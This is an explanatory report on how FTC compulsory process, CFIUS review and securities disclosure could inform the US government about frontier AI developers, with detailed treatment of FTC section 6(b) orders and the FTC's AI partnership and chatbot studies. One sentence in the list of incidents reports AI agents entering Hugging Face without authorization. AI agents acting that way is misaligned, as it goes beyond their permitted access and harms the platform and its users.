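# What the FTC, CFIUS and securities disclosure can tell the US government about AI companies

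## What would a government need to know about an AI company, and which general powers could tell it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. National security officials want to know what these companies have built, who can access it and what has gone wrong with it, but no comprehensive federal statute requires the companies to tell them. Federal agencies do have general powers to get information from businesses, and three of these already apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to answer questions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American firms. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their business and its risks. All three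 began decades before frontier models existed, for purposes unrelated to AI.

### Why anyone would look to general powers

The United States has a growing number of state laws and several executive orders on AI, but no single federal law on its development or use, according to two Cravath, Swaine & Moore lawyers writing in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), published in October. That was still true in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which Congress had passed. AI bills tend to stall well before a floor vote. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

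The federal government briefly required some AI companies to report to it. In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the resulting model, how they guarded it, and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the oversight under his own order of June 2026 as voluntary, with no license or clearance required before release. Agencies were to decide, in a classified process, which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft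 allowed 90 days, which Slaughter and May say the White House cut to address industry concerns. The administration finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In late September six companies also signed a White House accord on safety controls. It has no enforcement mechanism, and most of the information it generates stays inside the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the outside auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's own board. The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These terms do not give any security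 agency a right to read the audit.

The White House can get more from a company by pressuring it than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Hashim and colleagues say one pending bill, which would require a license before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. So officials probably learn a lot through pressure and goodwill. But pressure works best when somebody in government already knows there is something to ask about, and it depends on who holds office. The Cravath lawyers report worries that decisions in this area rest with a small number of officials, several of whom have left.

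The three pending bills would replace this with a fixed duty. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The bills face a divided government after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Even if the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, passed quickly, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The administration has said it would rather enforce existing laws. Its interagency Super Intelligence Force, whose vice chairs include FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, is studying how existing liability law applies to AI companies. For at least the next year or two, a government that wants a legally enforceable answer from a developer will mostly have to rely on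 general statutes.

### Six things worth knowing

Whether those statutes help depends on what the government needs to find out. Security-relevant visibility means timely government knowledge of six things.

- A developer's model capabilities, meaning what its models can do and above all what damage they could do. The plainest example is the result of a test in which a model tries to break into a computer network unaided. A real case came up in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed discoveries that bear on cryptography. The National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptographic standards, while the White House maintained that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Officials could disagree about how urgent the matter was because the companies had come forward.
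- Training runs and computing power. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and a useful fact about one would be that a developer starts next month on a run several times larger than any before. Financial news gives only the outline. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, but a sum like that leaves open what the chips will be doing in any given month.
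- Protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and whoever copies them has the model. The event to worry about is a theft by a foreign intelligence service. A milder version happened in March 2023, when someone posted online the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers only. Nobody could take them back.
- Incidents, such as the one in July 2026 in which a large number of AI agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization.
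- Internal use of unreleased models. A developer may have a model at work inside the company for months before the public sees it, for example writing the code for its successor. An official who watches product launches would miss this entirely.
- Foreign ownership or access. On the ownership side, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the Japanese group SoftBank among the investors expected in OpenAI's current funding round. On the access side, a useful fact would be which foreign organizations can use a restricted model.

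The June directive to Anthropic shows how hard that last fact can be to establish. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had trouble verifying its users' nationality in real time, and on 12 June it cut off everyone. Two weeks later, more than 100 approved American organizations and agencies regained access to one of the models. The government lifted the restrictions four days after that, though limits on that model remained for organizations outside the United States. An agency cannot immediately get information that a company has not collected. At best, it can require the company to start collecting it.

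The list is a judgment about what matters, but not an unusual one. The 2023 order covered training, weights and test results. Incident reports are central to the FRONTIER Act, another of the three pending bills. Its original version would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model in an emergency. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the reworked version would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Foreign ownership has been a security concern in other industries for half a century.

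The six items also affect how to interpret one another, so a power that reveals only one can give officials a misleading picture as well as an incomplete one. A high score on a hacking test is more worrying if a contractor can download the weights than if they are kept on a well-guarded server. An official who learns of a large training run, but not that the company is using the resulting model internally, will date the start of the risk to the model's release, which may be months too late.

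"Timely" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. For capabilities, the 30 days in the June order suggest roughly how much time the government thinks is useful for examining a model before its public release. If someone steals model weights or an agent gets loose on somebody else's network, the government needs to know within hours or days. A full and accurate account a year later can still help to write a law or win a case, but it is too late to contain the damage.

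### Three powers built for other purposes

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 extended its mandate to unfair or deceptive practices toward consumers. The agency has two main ways to require information from a company. A section 6(b) order requires written answers in a special report, and the FTC can use it for a study with no law enforcement purpose. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony, which the FTC uses when investigating a possible violation of law. Both are compulsory process, meaning a court can enforce them. The FTC decides when to use them, and no particular event at the company has to come first. Ferguson has opened an investigation into possible violations of law by several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives as well as documents.

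CFIUS is an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury Department. President Ford set it up in 1975, when Americans were worried about investment by oil-exporting states. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds, and a 2018 law extended CFIUS's reach to some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. CFIUS review is the only one of the three powers whose purpose is national security, and the committee includes departments such as Defense and Homeland Security. A review requires a covered transaction, which is a foreign investment or acquisition within CFIUS's jurisdiction. The parties can report a deal in a short declaration or a longer notice. CFIUS can also look for deals that nobody reported, called non-notified transactions. If a deal worries the committee, it can let the deal proceed under a mitigation agreement,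 a set of binding conditions that officials continue to monitor.

Congress began requiring securities disclosure after the stock market crash of 1929, so that investors could judge what they were buying. It passed the Securities Act in 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, and the second act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main trigger for disclosure is a sale of shares to the public. Before the sale, a US company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Afterwards it files annual and quarterly reports, and prompt reports of certain major events. Much of what a company must disclose depends on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. Unlike under an FTC order, the company writes its own account, following general rules, for readers interested in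 the value of their shares. A dangerous capability with no visible effect on revenue, lawsuits or reputation may not count as material.

### Five tests for each power

A statute that seems powerful may still give a security official little useful information. Five questions help identify where a power falls short.

1. Which companies does it reach? A rule that binds companies with listed shares may miss a private developer whose models are just as capable.
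2. What triggers it? Some powers wait for an event, such as a share sale or a foreign investment, and the event may have no connection with the moment at which something dangerous happens. Others wait for an official to become curious.
3. What may the agency ask? The answer depends on the purpose in the statute. An investor's question about a cyberattack is what it will cost, while a security agency wants to know what the attacker took.
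4. How fast do answers arrive? This includes the time the company has to reply, the time lawyers on both sides spend narrowing the request, and the time the agency needs to make sense of what it gets.
5. Which officials may read the answers? Confidentiality rules can keep a document inside the agency that obtained it. A public filing has no such problem, but foreign governments can read it as well, which gives a company a respectable reason to keep it vague.

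A good score on four of these does not make up for a failure on the fifth. CFIUS includes defense officials, but it has no transaction to review if a developer takes no foreign money. An FTC lawyer can ask a developer detailed questions, but is unlikely to ask what an unreleased model is doing without having heard of it. So it makes little sense to call a power "strong" or "weak" in general. The FTC's may be strong for reconstructing an incident but nearly useless for learning about one in the week it happens.

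### Which developers are public companies

The reach of securities law over AI companies grew a great deal during 2026. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June, and Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI is still private. A year earlier Anthropic and xAI were private too, so the common claim that securities disclosure hardly applies to the AI laboratories was about right for three of the five.

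The four public companies, however, differ in how much they depend on AI. Anthropic's business is its models, so a serious problem with one of them is a problem for the whole company. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet. At companies of that size, an event inside the AI division has to be much larger before a reasonable investor would care. Two developers could therefore have the same incident and correctly reach different conclusions about whether they have to report it.

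OpenAI is in between, because in June it sent the SEC draft paperwork for a share offering under a procedure that keeps the draft confidential (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). SEC staff can therefore read a description of the company that investors and the rest of the public cannot yet see. OpenAI had planned to list before the end of the year, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the offering had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, Exame was reporting that the company was working toward the first half of that year.

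## What can the FTC compel an AI company to disclose?

The FTC can demand information from for-profit companies whose business affects commerce, whether or not their shares are listed, so its powers apply to OpenAI as much as to Alphabet. On paper, these powers are broad enough to cover most of the six things a security official would want to know. The FTC's stated reason for asking tends to limit them, because it determines which legal instrument the agency may use and which questions a court will enforce.

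### How a section 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 46) lets the agency require a company to file "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about its organization, business, conduct, practices and management. The agency can use this power for a study without suspecting a company of wrongdoing (FTC 2025).

The process starts with a vote of the commissioners. In January 2024, for example, they voted 3-0 to send orders to five companies for a study of AI partnerships. The FTC then serves the order, and the time to respond runs from the day the company receives it. The statute requires only that this be a "reasonable period", and the FTC allowed 45 days in that study.

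The company can then negotiate with FTC staff. The agency's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), normally give it 14 days to meet them, and it must bring people who know how it keeps its records. Senior staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadline without going back to the commissioners. A company that still objects has 20 days from service to petition the commissioners to limit or quash the order, but they will not consider the petition if the company skipped the meeting. The FTC proposed that condition in a revision of its rules that, according to the Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012), was meant to make them consistent and workable. A petition pauses the deadline for answering the disputed questions, and the commissioners have 40 days to rule on it. The petition is made public, apart from any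 confidential details, so a company that fights an order usually has to reveal that the order exists.

The company then files its written report, under oath if the FTC requires it. If the company does not file, the FTC can issue a notice of default, and a daily penalty begins 30 days later. The U.S. Code sets the penalty at $100 a day, and the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) lists the inflation-adjusted amount as $698. A year of penalties would total about $255,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer, and the government would have to sue to collect it.

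A court order is more serious. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can, at the FTC's request, ask a federal court to order compliance. Anyone who defies the court faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and a willfully false statement in a required report can bring up to three years. A developer therefore has good reason not to lie in a report, though it might still decide to submit one late.

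The FTC may publish what it learns when it thinks doing so is in the public interest, but it isn't required to, and it must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### How a civil investigative demand works

Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1, each civil investigative demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the legal provision that the conduct may violate. The FTC does not need evidence that anyone has broken the law, only "reason to believe" that the recipient may have relevant information. The recipient does not have to be the suspect, so a cloud provider, an outside laboratory that tested a model or a former employee could each receive a demand about a developer.

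Once the commissioners have passed a resolution authorizing compulsory process in a matter, any one of them can sign a demand. It can call for documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects. Whoever produces the documents has to swear that they are complete. When the FTC wants testimony from a company itself, the company picks the people who will speak for it, and their answers bind it. A witness can bring a lawyer, but can refuse a question only by claiming a legal right or privilege.

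The rules also let the FTC demand electronic media for inspection, copying or testing. An aggressive reading might include a copy of the model itself. The FTC would then hold model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal, so security officials would probably object.

A company can object to the demand as it would to a section 6(b) order, through a meeting, a petition and a ruling. The petition is due within 20 days or before the demand's own deadline, whichever comes first. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and disobeying the court is contempt. No daily penalty builds up in the meantime.

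The instrument the FTC can use depends on the purpose of its inquiry. When it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, which is most of what its consumer protection lawyers do, both the statute and the FTC's rules require it to use a civil investigative demand. Section 6(b) orders are for studies, competition investigations and what the rules call "reporting programs".

| | Section 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
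|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A study, a competition investigation or a reporting program. A study needs no suspected violation. | An investigation of a possible unfair or deceptive practice or antitrust violation |
| Content | A written report or answers to specific questions, under oath if the FTC requires it | Existing documents, objects, sworn written answers and sworn testimony |
| Speed | A "reasonable period" (45 days in the 2024 study). A petition can add weeks. | A reasonable date that the FTC sets, possibly within 20 days. A petition can add weeks. |
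| Remedy | Up to $698 a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default, and a court order | A court order, with punishment for contempt if the company disobeys it |

A company can slow both down. A developer that files its petition on day 20 can delay answering the disputed questions until about day 60 without going to court, and it then gets a new deadline. If it cooperates, it could hand over documents within a couple of weeks.

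### Which organizations are out of reach

Section 6(b) does not cover banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions or common carriers, which are businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms. These exemptions hardly matter for AI, since the only leading developer that might conceivably be exempt is xAI, whose owner SpaceX also sells satellite internet. The statute also lets the FTC demand reports from an exempt business when it needs them to investigate an industry that is not exempt, so it could probably question a bank about its loans to an AI data center. A separate, tighter rule lets the FTC study insurers, including any that cover AI companies against accidents, only when a majority of one of two congressional committees requests it.

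The FTC Act excludes genuine charities by defining a corporation as an entity that does business "for its own profit or that of its members". The developer this might affect is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganized so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation can weigh other goals alongside profit, but it is still a business run for profit, so the FTC can send it either kind of demand.

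Any records that only the foundation held, such as its board's discussions of safety, would be harder to obtain, because the foundation could argue that the FTC Act does not apply to it. The FTC might cite *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), in which the Supreme Court applied the Act to a nonprofit association that brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The comparison is imperfect, because the foundation is not a trade association working for its members. But the FTC may not need to win that argument. The section on civil investigative demands has its own definition of "person", which includes any legal entity and has no profit test, so the FTC could treat the foundation as a witness in an investigation of the company. OpenAI's lawyers might use its structure to contest a demand for a few months, but the structure probably does not put any important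 record beyond the FTC's reach.

### Does the Paperwork Reduction Act keep recipient lists short?

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons. Clearance requires public notice and comment, which takes months and reveals what the agency plans to ask. The Act exempts civil investigative demands, so the threshold is a problem mainly for section 6(b) studies.

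This gives the FTC an obvious incentive to stop at nine recipients, but the 2024 study had only five because it covered three investments: Microsoft's in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. The recipients were the companies on either side of those deals.

An order to the five leading developers would also go to fewer than ten persons, but the budget office's regulations presume that a request addressed to all or most of an industry involves ten or more, however many receive it. The FTC could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out how few companies train frontier models. It would do better to describe its recipients as five named companies than as "the frontier AI industry".

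### When a demand is lawful

The leading case on how much information an agency can demand began in the 1940s, when the FTC ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. An appeals court upheld most of the order, and the companies filed reports showing that they had complied. A little over four years later, the FTC used section 6 to order new and much more detailed reports, including the prices and terms on which each company had sold salt since January 1944. Two companies refused, complaining that the FTC had not accused them of any new violation and was on a "fishing expedition".

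In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC even while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the agency was on a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a court needs a live dispute before it can demand evidence, but an agency that enforces the law is more like a grand jury. It can investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Under the test from the case, a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

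The companies had also objected that the FTC had never used section 6 in this way. The Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, which would help the FTC if a developer called an order about AI capabilities unprecedented. A court can still review an order, and the FTC still cannot demand as a "report" anything Congress would not have understood the word to mean. But a company that finds an order too burdensome should first ask the FTC for better terms, which neither salt company had done.

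### Would an order for dangerous-capability results stand?

Suppose the FTC orders a developer to report the results of every test it ran in the past year for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The order also covers unreleased models.

The subject matter fits the statute easily, because testing a product is part of a company's conduct and practices. The FTC can make the order definite enough through drafting. Developers run different tests under different names, so the order would have to list the kinds of test and the dates it covers. A company would likely petition against a request for "all information about safety". The order's purpose raises more difficulty than its subject matter or its wording.

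An FTC order would be weakest if national security were its only stated purpose. The *Morton Salt* test requires the inquiry to be within the agency's authority, which for the FTC covers competition and consumer protection. The FTC's rules allow the President or another agency to request an investigation, so the Defense Department could suggest the order, but the FTC would still need a purpose within its own authority.

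A study of business practices looks much safer. The FTC could say it wants to learn how developers test powerful models before selling them, and how the results affect decisions to release. Section 6(b) allows this without a suspected violation, and a court would probably enforce the order. The developer's best objection would be that consumers can't buy its unreleased models. But a study of testing before release has to include those models, and a model in internal use is often the next product.

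Safety test results are most clearly relevant when the FTC suspects deception. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If a developer has told customers that a model passed its safety tests, the results are the obvious evidence of whether that is true. Results for unreleased models could also be relevant, for example if the developer had publicly promised to test every model before its own staff used it. The FTC might also suspect an unfair practice, meaning one that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. In both cases, the FTC would have to use a civil investigative demand and describe the conduct it was investigating.

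A developer could invoke that last rule to argue that a section 6(b) study of safety testing is really a deception investigation. This might work against a carelessly written order, but it would achieve little, since the FTC could send the same questions as a civil investigative demand.

On either basis, the FTC could probably order a company to hand over existing test results. It probably could not order new tests, at least under section 6(b), because making a company carry out experiments goes beyond asking it for a report. A developer that had never tested a model for biological risks could answer that it had no results, which would itself be useful to know.

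### Could section 6(b) become a standing reporting system?

Section 6(b) lets the FTC require annual reports as well as special ones. That suggests a more ambitious use, in which developers would regularly report on their training runs, capability tests, security and incidents without waiting for specific questions from the FTC.

The legal basis for requiring regular reports is better than one might expect. The FTC's current rules mention reporting programs, and the agency has run them before. A passage that Congress added to section 6 in 1980 refers to quarterly financial reports that the FTC had required under 6(b), so the agency can evidently require reports more than once a year. The passage also deals with the line-of-business program, which made large companies report figures separately for each of their industries. Many of them challenged the program in court, and in 1978 a federal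 appeals court in Washington upheld the FTC's orders.

The companies had more success in Congress, whose 1980 amendments allowed only sworn FTC staff to read an individual company's line-of-business report, limited the data to statistical uses and barred the FTC from giving other federal agencies data that identified a company. The amendments also required the FTC to reduce the burden of its quarterly reports on small businesses. Those restrictions do not apply to a new AI program, but they show how Congress might respond to one. If Congress imposed the same terms, security officials would learn nothing from the program about any particular developer.

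The program would also need a purpose related to competition or consumers, and later commissioners could end it. The FTC would need people with technical skills to read the reports. Ferguson (2025) told Congress that the FTC had 1,221 staff and $425.7 million in fiscal 2025, which had to cover all its work, including mergers, fraud and children's privacy. Experts from other departments could help, since the U.S. Code allows the President to detail officials from those departments to the FTC.

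An annual or quarterly questionnaire on testing and security looks legally sound if it goes to fewer than ten recipients or the budget office clears it. A duty to report each serious incident within, for example, 72 hours is more doubtful. Such a report is not annual, so a court would have to decide whether a report due after each incident counts as "special". Even if the FTC won that point, the daily penalty would be almost useless for enforcing the deadline, because it starts only 30 days after a notice of default, and the FTC cannot send that notice until it learns of the incident.

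## What did the FTC's two studies of AI companies ask and find?

The FTC has used section 6(b) twice to study the companies that build frontier models. It opened a partnerships study in January 2024 to learn what Microsoft, Amazon and Google were getting for their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it opened a chatbot study, mainly to learn how companies protect children who talk to AI companions. Between them, the two sets of orders went to all five leading developers.

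Neither study had a national security purpose, but together they are good evidence of what information the FTC can get in practice. In the partnerships study, staff obtained contracts, board notes and internal strategy papers, and published a heavily redacted account within a year. The FTC asked much more about safety testing in its chatbot orders, but it had apparently not published any findings by early December 2026. It did not ask in either study how a developer guards its model weights or what it does internally with unreleased models.

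### What the FTC asked about the partnerships

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power. By late 2023, journalists had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services in return for the money. FTC staff thought the press coverage and company announcements left too much unexplained. The five requests they sent appear in an appendix to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the report that came out of the study. Each company had to provide:

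1. the agreements with its partner, including any side letters, and an explanation of every strategic reason for the deal;
2. evidence of its influence over the partner, including over product launches, pricing and hiring, with the dates and subjects of regular meetings;
3. analyses written for senior management about the deal's likely effects;
4. senior management's documents since January 2022 on exclusive or privileged access, competition in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply others;
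5. anything it had given to another government body, American or foreign, in an inquiry into the same matters.

The FTC could use Request 5 to read what the companies had told competition authorities in Britain, France and the European Union, which were looking at some of the same deals. A similar request in a study of safety testing would bring in any results that a developer had already shared with a foreign government.

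FTC staff kept the requests narrow because the deals were changing quickly and they wanted to publish while the findings were still useful. They didn't ask what the models could do, except where executives had discussed it while assessing the competition.

### Money and computing power

The report lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic, a total of $24.3 billion. These figures came from press reports, company announcements and one of Microsoft's securities filings, so the FTC did not need compulsory process to find them. The public text omits any confidential figures the FTC obtained.

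The orders were more useful for showing how the money moved. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, and Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was also $4 billion. Much of the investment would therefore come back to Amazon as revenue. Staff called this "circular spending" and concluded that the cloud companies were, to a significant extent, investing in the form of computing power. Investing this way also limited their risk. One provider wrote that it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

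At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that its investments were separate from its cloud contracts, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. This is a good argument for compulsory process, because companies answering a voluntary questionnaire would probably have repeated what they said in public.

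Staff also found that some discounts on computing were much larger than those the providers advertised. They could not tell whether other big customers got similar terms, because they had not asked. Other documents described a shortage of GPUs, the chips widely used to train and run AI models. One employee of a cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs. One provider admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods.

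This gives an official a fair idea of how much computing power a developer has secured and from whom, but a much weaker idea of its training runs, because a developer can use its cloud commitment to train models, run them for customers or store data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. At that price, a $4 billion contract could pay for a few large runs or for years of serving customers. Officials would need the developer's training schedule to know which.

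### What the cloud companies could see and influence

According to press reports that FTC staff cited, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. OpenAI's less conventional arrangement gave Microsoft a share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Internal documents confirmed that revenue also passed between partners, but the FTC blacked out the details. Some companies had considered that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner outright, and others were less keen on the idea.

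The cloud companies had fairly limited formal control over the developers. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff noted that the companies differed in how much they used these rights.

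In at least one partnership, the contract effectively barred the developer from offering a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The cloud company would then need the model ready to run by release day at the latest. An agency that wanted to learn about a model before its release could therefore ask the cloud company as well as the developer.

Staff also found that several partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of the developers' core assets, including models, training methods and source code. Some of the agreements let the cloud companies test or sell what they received. At least one partnership provided for exchanges of employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could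 see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

The cloud companies also learned about their partners' plans. One received weekly revenue data. A document quoted in a blog post by FTC staff described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." Cloud companies need to know what their largest customers will want because they have to build data centers years in advance. A cloud company may therefore have a better forecast of a developer's computing needs than any government agency does.

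FTC staff worried about this because the cloud companies build their own models and could use what they learned to compete with their partners. A security official would also worry about theft, because if two companies can access a model, a thief has two sets of networks and employees to target. But "access" can mean anything from sending questions to a model to holding a copy of its weights, and the public text rarely makes clear which. The report identifies some of the places where valuable technology might be, but the FTC didn't ask what either company did to prevent theft, so officials would need another inquiry to find out how well the companies protect it.

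### What the redactions hide

To keep confidential information out of the published report, the FTC removed the size of discounts, the company names in most quotations, and some whole passages. For example, staff introduced a quotation about a possible acquisition and then blacked out the quotation. They did much the same with an example of what a cloud company had learned about its partner's infrastructure needs.

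Staff also worded many findings so that readers couldn't tell which companies they described. "At least one partnership" could mean one of the three deals or all of them. This may not matter much in a general debate about competition, but it matters a great deal for security, because an official who reads that "at least one" developer shares its source code can't tell whether to call OpenAI or Anthropic.

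The unredacted documents are still evidence that section 6(b) works, because the five companies handed over material they plainly regarded as sensitive. One described the developers' financial information as sensitive. The published report therefore contains less than the FTC knew in September 2024, when the companies finished responding.

### The partial dissents, and what happened next

All five commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, according to the FTC. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to one section, in which staff listed "areas to watch". Staff suggested that the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, lock OpenAI and Anthropic into their current cloud providers, and give those providers an unfair advantage in information.

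Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand the partnerships. He thought the internal documents added valuable insights to what was already known. The study covered only three deals and took less than a year. He wrote that this might have been the right approach for such a fast-moving industry, but that it gave staff no basis for broad conclusions about the industry's future. Staff had themselves said that judging the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism."

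He also said the FTC should stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition. But he thought it should not rush to regulate AI, because that could stifle the technology or push its development into countries hostile to the United States.

Holyoak shared Ferguson's objection, and Ferguson joined her statement. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the report because it described a few important deals in more detail than anyone outside the companies had seen before. She most wanted to learn more about speech, and suggested that the FTC might later look at whether contracts between AI companies restrict what consumers can say or see.

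Both dissenting commissioners accepted the factual account of the contracts, computing commitments and technology sharing, which covers most of what interests a security official. They objected to predictions about competition, which an official concerned with espionage or dangerous capabilities would not have relied on.

FTC staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and their blog post ended with six questions for future work. One was how cloud companies share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, which also affects how many people can access a partner's technology. Ferguson became chairman within days of the report's release. The FTC's next 6(b) orders to frontier developers were about a different subject.

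### What the FTC asked about companion chatbots

The FTC announced the chatbot study on 11 September 2025, after a 3-0 vote. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Anthropic did not receive an order. The companies had 45 days to respond, as in the partnerships study. In its cover letter, the FTC (2025) asked each company to arrange a call with staff by 25 September.

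The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered requests, many with long lists of parts, and covers the period since January 2022. It defines an AI companion as a generative AI program that can simulate human communication by offering, for example, emotional support, educational or professional advice, or entertainment. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini fit this definition, so the study is wider than its name suggests.

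If a company built the model behind its chatbot, the FTC required it to describe the training data and how it had trained, tested and red-teamed the model. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The company also had to describe each assessment of possible harm it made before releasing the product or a materially improved version. For each assessment, the FTC asked what harms the company looked for, how it measured them and what result was good enough for release. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered, why it rejected any of them, and the job title of whoever approved the release.

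The companies had to explain how they detect harm after releasing a product, whether through automated filters, human reviewers or complaints. The FTC asked for records of each output that a company had linked to a harm, with the date, the user's age group and the company's response. It also asked for monthly complaint figures and all documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. The last request could be especially revealing because it required every relevant document, while on many other topics a company could choose documents "sufficient to show" the answer.

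**Minors.** The FTC asked how companies estimate users' ages, which methods they had rejected, and what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. It requested usage figures by age group, including time spent with the chatbot. It also asked how each company had decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, and how common such conversations were.

Companies had to report each product's monthly revenue and profit and explain any link they had found between revenue and the time people spend using the product. The FTC also asked what personal information they collect, what they infer from conversations, how long they keep the information and with whom they share it. They also had to explain who inside the company can access the information and how they monitor that access.

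In the last part of the data request, the FTC asked who can access users' personal information, for what purpose, and whether anyone checks the access logs. A security official would ask very similar questions about model weights. The FTC did not ask them about weights, but it evidently knows how to write such questions.

### Could the chatbot order bring in dangerous-capability tests?

The order, read literally, might cover some of them. It defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's outputs, use, design or software, and does not limit the effect to the person using the chatbot. If a model gave someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, that would be an adverse effect of its output in the ordinary sense of the words. The request about how developers tested and red-teamed their models also makes no exception for tests of hacking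 or weapons skills.

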